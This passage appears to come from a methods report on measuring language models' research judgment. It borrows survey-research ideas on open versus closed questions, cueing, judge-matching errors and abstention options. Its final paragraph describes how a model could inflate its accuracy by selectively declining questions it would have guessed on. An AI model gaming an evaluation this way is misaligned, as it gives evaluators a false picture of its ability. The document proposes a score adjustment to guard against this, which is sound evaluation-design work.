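Survey researchers have studied the same problem in people. *3.5.2 Wiki surveys*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, reproduces two forms of a question from an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser (1979). The closed form asks people which of five things they would most prefer in a job: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, or important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. The open form asks the same question without a list. The two forms produced very different results.

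Schuman and his colleagues also compared open and closed questions on other topics, such as the most important problem facing the United States. The answers sometimes differed, but both forms gave reasonable and informative data. A closed question isn't necessarily wrong, but its results show preferences among the listed answers. Someone may choose job security from a card but not think to mention it when asked an open question.

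Examiners in medical education call this effect *cueing*. A candidate may pick out a rare disease from a list as the diagnosis when they would not have thought of it in front of a patient. Cueing can also lower a score if an attractive wrong answer draws a candidate away from a diagnosis they would have reached alone. The options in a research probe can have both effects, so a model's score could in principle understate its judgment on some projects.

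Survey practice offers a partial remedy. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), a practitioner's summary of Schuman and Presser's later book, recommends starting with open questions and testing a lot. For a research probe, this would mean asking researchers and models for directions first, then writing the options from their answers. Survey researchers also sometimes give an open follow-up question to a random sample of people who answered a closed one, which costs less than asking everyone.

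### Asking for proposals first

Survey experiments give the open and closed forms of a question to different groups because people can't forget a list of options once they have seen it. A model with no memory between conversations can answer both forms. The following procedure uses this to measure separately how well a model proposes directions and how well it chooses among them.

1. Show the model the research situation with no options. Ask for five possible next directions of one sentence each, ranked from best to worst. Repeat this several times, since one list may show only some of the ideas that the model would produce.
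2. Have a judge compare each proposal with the keyed option and the distractor, without knowing which is which. Fix the rule for a match before seeing any results.
3. Start a new conversation and show the options. Add the model's highest-ranked proposal that matched neither of them, and "none of these". Have a different model rewrite every direction in the same style and length, so that the model can't recognize its own wording.
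4. Show the directions in balanced orders, as with any question that has more than two options.
5. Run the ordinary two-option question as well, so that the result is comparable with other probes.

Suppose a probe has 80 questions, and a model produces these results.

| | Keyed direction among its proposals | Keyed direction not among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Picked the keyed option from the pair | 20 | 36 | 56 |
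| Ranked the keyed direction first, unaided | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The model picked the better of two directions on 70% of projects (56 of 80) but succeeded unaided on 19% (15 of 80). In 36 of its 56 correct picks, it chose a direction it hadn't proposed. It also picked correctly more often on projects where it had found the direction itself (83% against 64%), so multiplying its finding rate by its overall two-option score would give a slightly wrong estimate of unaided success. The evaluator can count the 15 unaided successes instead.

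A model may pick the keyed direction from a pair but choose its own proposal from a longer list that includes it. Its second choice reveals a disagreement with the key that was not visible in the first, but the evaluator still has to find out whether the model's proposal is any good.

Asking for the list five times on each of 80 questions takes only 400 prompts per model, but matching the 2,000 proposals they produce takes more work.

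### Matching errors

Whether two research directions are the same is partly a matter of judgment. Gong and colleagues have their judge compare the part of the project that each decision acts on and the operation it performs, scoring each comparison from 0 to 2. Under their scoring guide, the judge ignores concrete choices such as exact numbers.

| What the researchers did | Proposal | Same part | Same operation | Total |
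|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the method without one of its training objectives | Permanently remove that objective | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Replace the training algorithm with AdamW | Replace the tool that splits text into units | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Increase the batch size to 128 | Decrease the batch size to 32 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

An answer can therefore score 2 in total while proposing the opposite of what the researchers did, and even an answer that scores 3 can confuse testing a component with deciding to drop it. An evaluator who needs a yes-or-no match should require full marks on both parts.

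On some probes, a proposal that gets full marks for matching the keyed option may also match the distractor. In the Taste-Bench fork about the corrupted table of word representations, for example, both options repair the same table, so a judge who ignored the method of repair could match a proposal for either option to both. The evaluator should compare each proposal with both options and count it as finding the keyed direction only if it matches the keyed option alone.

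The judge in Gong and colleagues' test gave full marks to every paraphrase of the right decision. But it was too lenient with decisions that were close but different, giving them an average score of 2.39 when the intended score was 2. A second judge, Claude Opus 5, was even more lenient, with an average of 2.68, though its result is weaker evidence because it also wrote those test decisions.

A judge's false matches add up when a model makes several proposals per question. Suppose a model makes five proposals per question and its true finding rate is 30%, while the judge misses 20% of real matches and wrongly matches 5% of the other proposals. On questions where the model found nothing, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The measured finding rate would be about 41%, or about 28% if the judge wrongly matched only 1% of the other proposals.

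An evaluator can estimate the false-match rate by comparing each list of proposals with the keyed direction from an unrelated project, where any match is an error. This probably underestimates the rate, because proposals resemble their own project's keyed direction more closely. Distractors from similar papers give a more demanding check, although a match may be correct if the model did propose that direction.

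The number of proposals must also be the same for every model. Gong and colleagues tell their judge not to pick the best match from an answer that contains several alternatives. Without such a rule, a model could raise its score by listing as many alternatives as possible.

### Good proposals that the key lacks

Some unmatched proposals will be good. The answer key in the future-direction probe contains only what the authors wrote down, and Taste-Bench records only the directions that some agent tried. Counting every unmatched proposal as a failure would understate the model's ability, perhaps by a lot in open-ended research, where many directions are reasonable.

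Experts could rate the unmatched proposals, but their ratings may favor the model. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas, some written by experts and some generated by a language model, and reviewers scored the ideas before and after execution. The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure (novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality), and the human ideas ended up ahead on many of them. An expert who reads a one-sentence proposal has even less information than those reviewers had, so a favorable rating is weak evidence that the direction would work.

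Where a test can score results automatically, as in Taste-Bench's software tasks, an evaluator should run a sample of the unmatched proposals and record the results. Each should be run several times, because one failure may reflect poor execution. Proposals that would take months to carry out can't be tested this way. Instead, the evaluator can have researchers compare each proposal with the keyed direction, without knowing which came from the model, and report how often they prefer the proposal. But it would be more honest to report three separate shares: proposals that match the key, proposals that researchers judged at least as good, and the rest. Only the first share can be compared across probes that use the same key.

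### Letting the model decline

Participants in the human pilot of the future-direction probe could decline to choose if the context was insufficient, the options were unclear or they lacked expertise. Trehan and Chopra recorded 12.0% of the responses as abstentions. The eight models could not abstain, so every answer they gave counted for one option or the other.

The pilot's 61.1% agreement with the authors leaves out abstentions. If participants had tossed a coin instead of abstaining, agreement would have been about 59.7% (58 plus half of 13, out of 108), and if every abstention counted as a disagreement, it would have been 53.7%. The coin-toss figure is the better comparison for a model that had to answer, though using it doesn't change which models score above people on the mean-order score.

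A model's pick may follow the order of the options when it is undecided between two good directions or when it judges both to be bad. Order-dependent picks are therefore a poor substitute for abstentions.

A probe should therefore offer two ways to decline. "None of these" means that the model has judged the options and would pursue something else, while "can't tell" means that the research situation doesn't include enough information to judge them. Survey researchers have long treated "don't know" answers as a design question. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews them alongside open and closed questions, and Effortmark advises anyone who wants informed opinions to offer a "don't know" option.

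The evaluator also has to check that the model uses these answers sensibly, since it might never decline or might decline whenever a question is hard. When a keyed direction has two distractors, as in the future-direction probe, the evaluator can show only the distractors, and the model should then choose "none of these" more often. If the model declines equally often with and without the keyed option, the evaluator can learn little about the directions from its refusals.

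A model can raise its accuracy on the pairs it answers by declining the ones it would have guessed on. Suppose it would get 56 of 80 pairs right (70%) if it had to answer them all. If it declines 20 pairs on which it would have been guessing, it gets 46 of the remaining 60 right, or 77%, with no better judgment. Giving half a point for each declined pair brings the score back to 70%, because a guess between two options is right half the time on average. The evaluator should publish this adjusted score with the number of pairs declined, and count "none of these" separately, since a model that gives that answer may have a better direction to propose.
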